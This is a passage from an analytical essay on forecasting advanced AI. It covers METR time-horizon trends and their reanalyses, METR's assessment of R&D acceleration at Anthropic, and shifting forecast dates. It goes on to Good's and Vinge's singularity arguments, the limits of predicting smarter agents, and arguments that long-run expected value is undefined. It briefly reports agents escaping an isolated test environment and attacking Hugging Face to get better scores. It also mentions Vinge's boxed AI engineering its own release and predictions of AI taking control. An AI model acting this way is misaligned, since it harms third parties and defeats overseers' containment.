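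They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for extrapolation, because the tasks in their data stop at about 30 hours and the relationship between task length and difficulty could change again beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI systems than week-long ones, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little gain in ability. If difficulty instead rises steeply with length, the horizon could stall while ability keeps improving.

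The second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. It allowed for failed attempts, small samples and estimated times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date of a given horizon by four or five months. Whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

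Knowing the past rate of progress reliably doesn't settle which curve future progress will follow. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to the larger set of tasks and found that they matched the data almost equally well, though their predictions for the future differed widely. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like those of the Celsius scale. Whether growth looks exponential therefore depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings.

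### From test tasks to real work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to show how soon AI could replace workers, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require using a scarce resource sparingly, and none involves other agents. METR acknowledges these differences from real work, and has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

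Companies have begun to publish results from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a modest 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

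The results are much less impressive at higher reliability. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from general ability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. The original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

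A constant gap would matter less than it looks from those numbers. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's latest pace, performance on real work would trail benchmark performance by about a year and a half. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to a benchmark forecast won't give an accurate forecast for real research. Four months is a short period, though, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

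### METR's study of Anthropic

Faster AI research could in turn speed up the trend. To find out whether this had begun, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic combines many test results into one ability score, and METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Weighing all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

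Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, suggesting a share of about 80%. If the company's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, its pace would have reached about 1.2 without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's reasons in the newsletter thezvi: faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and staff reported large gains from using AI. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

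Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public evidence also has other possible explanations. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Still, the reported speed-up was larger than well-informed people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

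### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times and has also changed the milestone it forecasts. The table shows the forecasts of Eli Lifland, whose settings for the earlier model appeared in the discussion of AI 2027.

| When | Milestone | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI 2027 model, 2025 | Superhuman coder: outdoes the company's best engineer | 2030 |
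| December 2025 | Automated coder: replaces a leading AI project's entire coding staff | mid-2032 |
| Just before METR's report, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: makes all human AI researchers obsolete | about 2030 |
| After METR's report, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The December 2025 model predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had predicted. The shift came less from new data than from changed assumptions, as the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. With Lifland's settings, the model's median was late 2030, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. The full forecast was wide, with a 10% chance of full automation by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

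Lifland had already moved his dates earlier again before METR's report. A system that makes all human AI researchers obsolete can also do all the coding, so the median date for an automated coder can't be later than the median for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland's median for the researcher was about 2030, so he must have moved the coding date about two years earlier during 2026.

METR's report contradicted the assumption behind December's longer forecast. Research had apparently doubled in speed while people were still doing much of the work. According to a later issue of thezvi, Lifland and the group's other forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on them.

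In November 2026, a median of about 2030 meant a wait of roughly three and a half years. If progress were twice as fast, the wait would halve and the median would move to the middle of 2028. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives dates from the middle of 2029 to the beginning of 2028. A median in 2027 therefore depends on progress speeding up still more, which is the part of the forecast with the least data behind it.

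### Where informed people still disagree

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, also expects very rapid progress soon, and thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz presents these predictions as another reaction to METR's report. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of recent advances in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

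The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as good researchers, so automating the researchers would not speed it up in proportion. Erdil's median is later than Lifland's 2027 partly because the two dates are for different milestones, and AI could take over AI research well before it could do every other job.

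In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. They doubt that this must end in superintelligence, because they see a growing gap between tasks that a machine can check and open-ended ones. They also think the pace of AI's effects will depend largely on people and organisations, which change slowly. METR's results on judgement fit this view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that they were not surprising. Naam relies on company records of real work and expects benchmark forecasts to keep overshooting.

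Much of the disagreement therefore concerns whether success on checkable tasks will spread to research judgement. AI's success in mathematics is strong evidence that it can go far beyond routine work, but a computer can check a finished proof. It is harder to check whether someone chose the right experiment to run on a limited number of chips. If AI systems clearly got better at choosing research projects, that would count heavily against Kapoor and Naam. If AI kept improving at coding while the speed of research levelled off, that would count against Lifland.

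### What AI forecasters can and can't settle

AI systems have become good at forecasting current events. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter on forecasting, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. An agent from the company Preseen came third in the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. Partway through the summer round, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first. The newsletter's author works with Preseen and describes these tournaments as exhibitions more than strict comparisons.

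The agents' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. In half an hour, an agent can do research that would take a person a week, including a thorough search for how often similar events have happened.

Such an agent has much less evidence to use on questions about the long-run effects of AI. Machines have never replaced all AI researchers before, so there is no past frequency to look up. Feedback is also scarce. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive before 2029, and another gives 20%. Whatever happens, the result will favour one of them over the other by a factor of only four. By contrast, hundreds of questions about elections and prices can separate good forecasters from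 lucky ones within a year. Skill at those questions may partly carry over, but nobody has a comparable set of results for questions about what a society with far more capable AI would do. Many such questions also lack a complete list of possible answers.

Forecasters have done best on questions with clear answers a few months away. They have also been right that AI would keep improving steadily on tasks with automatic scoring, although since 2024 they have often underestimated the pace. They have been much less reliable about when AI will reach a milestone that combines many skills. Lifland's latest median forecast implies a date for automated coding at least four and a half years earlier than the one Lifland gave eleven months before, in December 2025. Forecasts of AI's wider effects are even harder to assess, because those effects depend on how people use the technology as well as on what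 it can do.

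## Does intelligence beyond our own make the future unpredictable in principle?

Better data could reduce many of the errors in AI forecasts. But according to several older arguments, no amount of data would make the future predictable, because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, or on minds that will think of things no person could.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

The British statistician I. J. Good was one of the first to argue that machines might design their own successors. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending more to build one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would teach the second machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one, and science would then develop explosively.

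Good (1966) gave the best-known form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

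Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not imply that the future is unpredictable. It is itself a forecast, and Good wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. The argument also does not specify how fast the explosion would happen.

The claim about unpredictability came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to work out what a character would do, and can't work out plans that only a much cleverer person would think of.

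Vinge (1993) applied the same idea to history in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that once intelligence greater than ours drives progress, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers had been the first to face this problem, which they saw as "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge nevertheless made many forecasts, including some about the world after superhuman intelligence arrives. Vinge would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030, and expected bans to fail because countries and companies compete. Vinge predicted that the new minds would not remain tools and might copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a mind locked up, and compared it to a prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly. Vinge was confident that, over some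 years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about a release, but had no idea what the advice would be.

The mind in that example is like ours but faster. Vinge thought a mind of a different quality would be much harder to picture, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Even such a difference gives no reason to discard every predictive model, because a dog that can't follow its owner's reasons for going to the vet can still learn that the car often goes there.

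### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper had a more general argument, which needs no superhuman minds. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, quotes it from Popper's 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its main steps are these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
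3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is decisive. If a physicist could state today a theory that physicists will first discover in 2040, along with the reasons for believing it, the physicist would already have the theory, so it would not be a discovery of 2040. Popper also gave a formal proof and credited the technique to Alan Turing.

This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can still predict that a discovery will come, or roughly when. Computer chips improved on schedule for four decades, although nobody at the start could have described the later inventions. The Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics, is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Telling the Future reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the problem in 2026. Anyone could have listed the two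 possible answers beforehand and bet on a date, but writing out the proof would have required solving the problem.

So the third step is too strong if it covers every feature of history. Popper himself held that the argument rules out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the result, and that it still allows predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

Masrani uses the argument against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh most in our choices. The argument is separate from Masrani's claim that long-run expected values are undefined. Ben Chugg, another critic, built on Masrani's earlier case against longtermism. Masrani holds that good long-range predictions rest on laws, which apply everywhere and always. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and that two moons of Uranus will collide in about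 a million years. Forecasts of advanced AI, in Masrani's view, rest on trends, which eventually stop. The book *The Population Bomb* wrongly predicted famines in the 1970s because it assumed that population would keep growing exponentially and that technology would not help.

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that forecasting AI and forecasting the climate differ only in degree. Climate scientists say how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a certain path. AI forecasters can likewise say what a given amount of computing power will cost if prices keep falling.

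Daniel is right that climate forecasts aren't built from laws alone. Emissions in 2080 depend on energy technology that nobody has invented yet, and Popper said we can't foresee such inventions. Masrani still has a good point about conditional forecasts. We can use physics to predict a lot about the warming that a given level of emissions would cause, but we have no comparable law for predicting what an AI system with a given amount of computing power will be able to do, let alone what it will do to society.

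Masrani accepts extrapolating trends over shorter periods but calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Popper's argument doesn't support that verdict, because people can predict AGI without specifying the discoveries that would lead to it, as they did when they predicted faster chips.

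David Deutsch goes further than Popper. In a passage quoted in Zender's notes, Deutsch holds that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome when new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events. Zender adds that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power, so they did not think it unlikely.

Intelligence beyond our own is a real difficulty for anyone who tries to list every possible future, but the claim that it makes the future unpredictable in principle seems too strong. Chess players invent new ideas during games, yet their ratings still give reliable odds, because there are many thousands of past games to check them against. Someone in 1900 could also have given a probability to "a new source of energy far more concentrated than coal" without imagining a reactor. Nobody could have defended that number, but this was due more to the lack of a track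 record than to any logical barrier.

### Can anyone predict a smarter agent?

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So, as *Vingean uncertainty* points out, the programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves to build a program that played better than they did.

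The argument is sound, but it applies only to exact predictions made in time to use them. Someone who guesses 60 per cent of the moves correctly, or who needs a year to work out each one, can't play like Deep Blue.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to extend it from single moves to whether an AI system is safe. They start from deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action.

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out.
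2. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent system would behave safely, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result in advance.
3. So no such procedure exists.

An outsider with a complete record of someone's brain might be able to predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the calculation would take far more work than the person's own thinking.

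The first premise looks too strong for the intended conclusion. A person can be unsure which job to take but quite sure of not choosing to become a contract killer. Similarly, we can be sure that a chess program with no code for resigning will play on, however long it searches. In both cases the result of the deliberation is unknown, but one of its features is predictable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that nobody knows how to build such a guarantee into a modern AI system, whose behaviour comes from training. That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that a guarantee is impossible.

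They also concede that the argument does not rule out predictions that are merely probable. People often predict their own choices with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. This leaves only the weaker claim that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. They still find this alarming, because a small chance of error matters a great deal when human extinction is at stake.

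In a 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues give a related proof. They consider a program that runs some other computation and harms people if that computation ever finishes. A checker that could determine whether every program is safe could also determine whether any given computation finishes, which no general procedure can do. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who discuss the paper, observe that the same reasoning shows that no general procedure can recognise every program that works as a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators, because they only need to check the ones they build.

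### Predicting the win without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their moves apart, so in any given position he would guess the same next move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better is still testable, because it predicts that Kasparov will win.

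Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident from a different starting point. The visitor can predict this because they know what the friend wants and trust the friend's ability to do it.

*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a novice gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The novice has identical expectations about each program's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue. Over 40 moves with 20 options each, there are about 10^52 possible sequences, so the novice has almost no chance of predicting the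 one Deep Blue will play, but can be almost certain that Deep Blue will win.

A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that the program saw something good that the novice missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A comment on *expected creative surprises* similarly notes that the more surprising a completely random opponent's moves are, the more confident one becomes of winning. The prediction therefore needs evidence of skill that is separate from the surprise itself.

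We can sometimes learn something about what an intelligent being has built without knowing its goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that it moved electrical power efficiently, whatever the power was for. Knowing the limits on an intelligence also helps us predict what it can do. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, and no machine, however intelligent, can send signals faster than light.

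### Where the reply stops working

The chess prediction depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that for AI systems, this assumes what we need to find out. If a system's goals are just a summary of what it tends to do, we must predict its behaviour before we can know its goals. If it learned its goals in training, we may have misread them. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Once outside with a pot of red paint, it paints the ground red, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Goals written directly into the system would solve the problem, but the most promising systems lack written-in goals of the required kind.

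Knowing the goal may not be enough when the route matters. Nobody minds which squares Kasparov's pieces end on, but a passenger would mind if the friend drove along the pavement to reach the airport. Telling the Future describes a 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get better test scores. It was not hard to guess that the agents would pursue high scores, but people needed to know about the attack.

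The list of available actions may also be incomplete. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In the wider world, we can't be so sure what is ruled out. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because it relies on facts that nobody then knew. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives geopolitics as a domain where the known rules don't firmly limit what a player can achieve.

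In the chess example, we can predict that Kasparov will win because his opponent is weaker. If the two players were equally strong, we could not predict the winner even if we knew both their goals perfectly. A future in which several highly capable AI systems have different goals could be like that, and then their intelligence would not help us predict the outcome.

### Is the singularity a meaningful idea?

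According to a philosophical argument published in 2023, researchers should stop using the concept of a technological singularity. On this account, the singularity is a mathematical artefact if taken literally, an idea the data don't support if taken as a metaphor, and otherwise a nonsense word.

Read literally, the singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite. A simple formula for water spiralling down a drain makes the water's speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so the speed at the centre is infinite. Real water never reaches infinite speed, and real machines will never have infinite intelligence. But the formula's failure at the centre doesn't mean that the water further out is slow. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that the infinity is impossible and still thinks that machines might far surpass people within a short time. This has been dismissed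 as having it both ways, but the two claims look consistent.

On the metaphorical reading, the singularity is a transformation of civilisation, and its supporters usually infer it from accelerating technology. Critics rightly object that an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, fits the same data. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate at 1% of the ceiling is still 99% of its starting value, so early data can hardly distinguish it from an exponential. But anyone who predicts a slowdown faces the same difficulty. Even if all growth levels off by natural law, as critics argue, the ceiling could still be high enough for AI to transform civilisation.

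The charge of nonsense is the weakest of the three. It relies on Popper's test that a scientific claim must be refutable by evidence. Vinge's claim passes at least in part, because he gave a range of dates and said that if no singularity was coming, improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. The case for plainer words is stronger. Forecasters can date and later check a milestone such as "AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete", whereas two people who disagree about "the singularity" may not be discussing the same event.

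### What can be known in advance

Suppose a company asks an AI system far better than any human engineer to design a cheaper battery. If the system really has that goal, the company can expect a cheaper battery. It can be even more confident that the battery won't give out more energy than went into it. But the company can't know the chemistry in advance, because it would then already have the design. It also can't know each step the system will take, or whether some of those steps will harm people in ways nobody thought to forbid.

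Similar predictions are safe for society as a whole. Energy and computation will stay finite, and highly capable systems will probably achieve many of their aims. Whether people will be better off is harder to predict, because that depends on what the systems aim at and how they pursue it. We can't predict this from limits on energy either, since a civilisation could use the same energy to make its inhabitants' lives very good or very bad.

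## Is the expected value of the long-run future undefined?

Some writers argue that the real long-run future has no expected value. The simplest argument for this rests on a mistake about infinite lists, but the most careful one is hard to dismiss.

### Infinitely many possible futures

The simplest argument began as an attack on a calculation in a draft paper defending longtermism, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They supposed that the future will contain a quadrillion people (10^15), and that $1 billion of grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. Multiplying these gives 10 billion lives, or ten per dollar. A $10,000 gift to AI safety would then save 100,000 lives in expectation, while the same gift to a malaria charity would save about three.

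Masrani (2020), in *against longtermism*, replied that there is no such expected number of future people: "In expectation, the future is undefined." Masrani argues that the set of possible futures is infinite, because we can add to any list of them a future in which somebody suddenly shouts "1", another in which somebody shouts "2", and so on. Masrani then pictures the futures as an endless row of balls, alternately white and black, where black means that humanity is wiped out. Half the balls seem to be black, but if the same balls are rearranged with two black ones after each white one, two-thirds seem to be black. Other arrangements give four-fifths or five-sixths. Masrani concludes that the probability of drawing a black ball has no meaning, so expected values over all possible futures have none either. Ben Chugg's companion post, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*,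 calls the mathematics of these calculations meaningless.

The example of the balls does show that we can't find a probability by counting the members of an infinite list. The members also can't all have the same probability, because probabilities must add up to one. The total would be infinite if each probability were the same number above zero, and zero if each were zero.

Unequal probabilities do work. If the first ball in the original row has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the probabilities add up to one. The black balls are the second, fourth, sixth and so on, so the probability of black is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. Rearranging the balls doesn't change this, because each ball keeps its probability and a sum of positive numbers has the same total in any order.

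The shouted numbers can have an expected value too. Suppose somebody shouts n with probability 1/2^n, and the resulting future is worth n. The expected value is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …, which is exactly 2. The sum is finite, even though there are infinitely many possible futures and no limit on how good they can be, because the probabilities fall much faster than the values rise. If the probabilities stay the same but the values change, the result can be different.

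| Value of the future in which somebody shouts n | Value × probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| n | n/2^n | 2 |
| 1.9^n | 0.95^n | 19 |
| 2^n | 1 | infinite |
| 2^n if n is odd, −2^n if n is even | 1 or −1 | undefined |

All four rows have the same infinite list of futures, so the length of the list can't cause the problem in the last two. A commenter under Masrani's *Proving too much* (2021) made the same point in general terms, arguing that the expected value is still defined with infinitely many futures if the good ones and the bad ones each contribute a finite total.

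Masrani also cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who allowed infinite sets into probability theory only as well-behaved limits of finite sets. The first row meets that condition. If nobody can shout a number above 10, the sum is 1.99, and it gets closer to 2 as that maximum rises.

### What the critics of longtermism really object to

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum debated the argument at length under Masrani's *A case against strong longtermism*. Several replied that it would also rule out ordinary probabilities. Elliott Thornley pointed out that there are infinitely many ways to roll a die, since somebody could shout any number while it is in the air, but the chance of rolling a one is still 1/6. Max Daniel said that by this reasoning, nobody could have a probability distribution for the number of guests at tomorrow's Christmas party.

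Daniel explains that we don't need a full description of every future. We can sort the futures by the one feature we care about, such as the number of guests, and ignore what anyone shouts. Longtermists can likewise sort futures by the number of people alive in a trillion years.

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that the argument proved too little as well as too much. If we were certain that the universe was finite in size and duration, all the expected values would be defined again. Masrani would presumably still object to calculations about the next billion years, in which case the infinite list was not the main problem.

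Daniel also separated two claims that Masrani might be making. The first is that no assignment of probabilities to the futures exists. This is false for shouted numbers, since we can choose a probability for each number and add the probabilities to get that of any group of numbers. The second is that many assignments exist and we have no good reason to prefer any one of them. When another commenter asked, Masrani confirmed that it was the second, and said that this was why the lack of data mattered so much.

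So the objection is about probabilities that nobody can defend. Masrani develops it in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, which treats probability as a tool. We give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because that is useful, and would choose another number if the die had landed in sand. Masrani argues that anyone who uses the tool must be able to show, with data or a physical theory, that their assumptions are better than other people's. This demand is reasonable for the 0.001% in the AI safety example, which was a supposition. But an expected value can still be calculated from a probability that nobody can defend, so the demand gives no reason to think that the expected value is undefined.

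In the same response, Masrani admits to "shifting the goalpost" and turns to the Pasadena game. An option that carries any chance of playing this game has no expected value. The game is a much better example, because the problem comes from the size of the payoffs. A commenter noted that it isn't a special problem for longtermists, because there is no particular reason to think that someone is more likely to play the game in a thousand years than today.

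### Hypotheses that promise too much

In the forum debate, Masrani invented a war over blueberries in the year 254,012,412 that causes an unfathomable amount of suffering. If you have to state the war's probability first, Masrani can always make the suffering large enough to outweigh your doubt, however low that probability is.

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, proved that a certain kind of ideal reasoner is always in that position. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical AI system described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every rule that a computer program could follow as a possible description of the world. The proof in de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, uses a simple setting in which the agent enters a whole number and the world returns another. The proof makes three assumptions.

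- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits its observations so far.
- These probabilities don't fall too fast. If we number all possible programs, there must be a computable formula that gives a minimum probability for the rule that program n follows, such as 1/2^n.
- The agent's utility function is computable and has no limit. (De Blanc allows some uncomputable functions too, if their size stays above a computable function that has no limit.)

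Short programs cause trouble for expected values because the numbers they print can grow much faster than their probabilities shrink. A program that prints 10^(10^10) is very short. Adding one more "10^" makes it slightly longer and perhaps a thousand times less probable, but multiplies the number it prints by a factor that itself has about 10^(10^10) digits. The proof makes this idea precise.

1. Choose an input k that the agent has not tried yet. Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for k, leaving out programs that never finish.
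2. B grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it. Suppose some computable function F did. Then we could write a program that finds its own number p in the list and outputs F(p). This is one of the first p programs, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the supposition.
3. Take the program that set the record B(j), and build a hypothesis from it. In this hypothetical world, everything so far has happened just as the agent observed, but entering k produces an outcome whose utility is at least B(j) in size. A program can find such an outcome by searching, because utility is computable and has no limit.
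4. The hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j), where q is some computable function. By step 2, B(j) is at least as large as q(j) for infinitely many values of j. In each of these cases, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 in size.
5. The terms of a sum must shrink towards zero if the sum is to settle on a finite total. Infinitely many of these terms don't, so there is no finite expected utility.

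B is closely related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which record the most that programs of each size can produce before they stop. The result is in one way worse than the Pasadena game, because no order of adding the terms gives a finite total. In the Pasadena game some orders do, because the terms shrink. A slowly rising utility function doesn't help. Even if utility is the logarithm of the number of happy lives, some short program describes a world with enough lives to make the logarithm enormous.

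De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the proof to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions. If that utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any plan is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, expected utility is undefined for every plan, and the agent can't use it to choose between them.

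Learning more would not help such an agent. The troublesome hypotheses match everything it has seen so far, so evidence of this kind never makes them less probable than they were at the start.

### Is there a way around the theorem?

A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to refute the 2007 theorem. It used a numbered list of hypotheses in which hypothesis i has a probability of 3/4^i and gives a utility of at most 2^i. The probabilities add up to one and utility has no limit, but the expected utility can't exceed 3(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is 3.

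The arithmetic is right, but the list leaves out hypotheses that the theorem requires. Commenters described a rule that agrees with one of the listed hypotheses on every observation so far and then gives completely different results. This rule is computable and fits the evidence, so the agent must give it a positive probability too. The post's author accepted this.

The counterexample fails, but it shows how someone could have an unbounded utility function and still have finite expected utilities, by giving zero probability to most of the strange hypotheses. One commenter's example of a hypothesis to rule out was that the laws of physics always hold except on one particular day.

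Another suggestion was to lower each hypothesis's probability in proportion to the value it predicts. This can keep the sum finite, but it breaks the second assumption. Some programs never finish, and there is no general way to tell which ones, so no formula could give a minimum for these probabilities. One commenter thought that people "oversell" the theorem because it requires a computable minimum for the probability of program n even when nobody knows whether program n describes a possible world.

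That is a fair warning against applying the theorem directly to people, who don't keep numbered lists of programs. A person's probabilities could fall fast enough to avoid the problem, but they would have to fall faster than any computable formula allows. The only obvious reason to doubt the more extravagant hypotheses exactly that much is to get a finite answer.

De Blanc lists four possible ways out: use fewer hypotheses, make utility depend on something besides perceptions, use an uncomputable utility function, or put limits on utility. De Blanc thought the last looked simplest, and found the assumption that utility depends on perceptions the most questionable. Basing utility on perceptions is like caring about the sight of one's family and friends instead of the people themselves. Dropping this assumption would put an agent outside the 2009 theorem, but would not guarantee that its expected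 utilities are finite.

### A model in which life spreads and dies out

In the March 2026 paper on the unexpected value of the future, Wilkinson starts from three claims that many moral philosophers accept. The argument doesn't require an offer to play a strange game or a list of every program.

- Impartiality: the value of a life doesn't depend on when or where someone lives it.
- Additivity: one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of the lives in it is at least as great.
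- Risk neutrality: the best option is the one with the highest expected total value.

Longtermists often rely on the same three claims. Wilkinson presented the problem in a 2022 working paper as one for longtermism in particular.

Beyond some point in the future, perhaps a thousand years away or perhaps a billion, we know almost nothing specific about what will happen. Wilkinson thinks it would be wildly overconfident to say that life has no chance of lasting to that point.

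Life that stays on one planet faces some risk of extinction every year and will eventually die out, but spreading to many places makes it safer. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so according to the standard model in cosmology, distant groups of galaxies will eventually move apart too fast for even light to pass between them. If life has spread to many of these groups by then, a disaster in one could never reach another, and all life would end only if a separate disaster struck each group.

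Wilkinson models the clusters like a population of simple organisms. In any period, each cluster has the same chance of founding a new one and the same chance of dying out, independently of the others. Founding is at least as likely as dying out. The total value after the chosen time is proportional to the number of cluster-years, the combined lifetimes of all the clusters. Because lives may be good or bad on average, the total is equally likely to be positive or negative.

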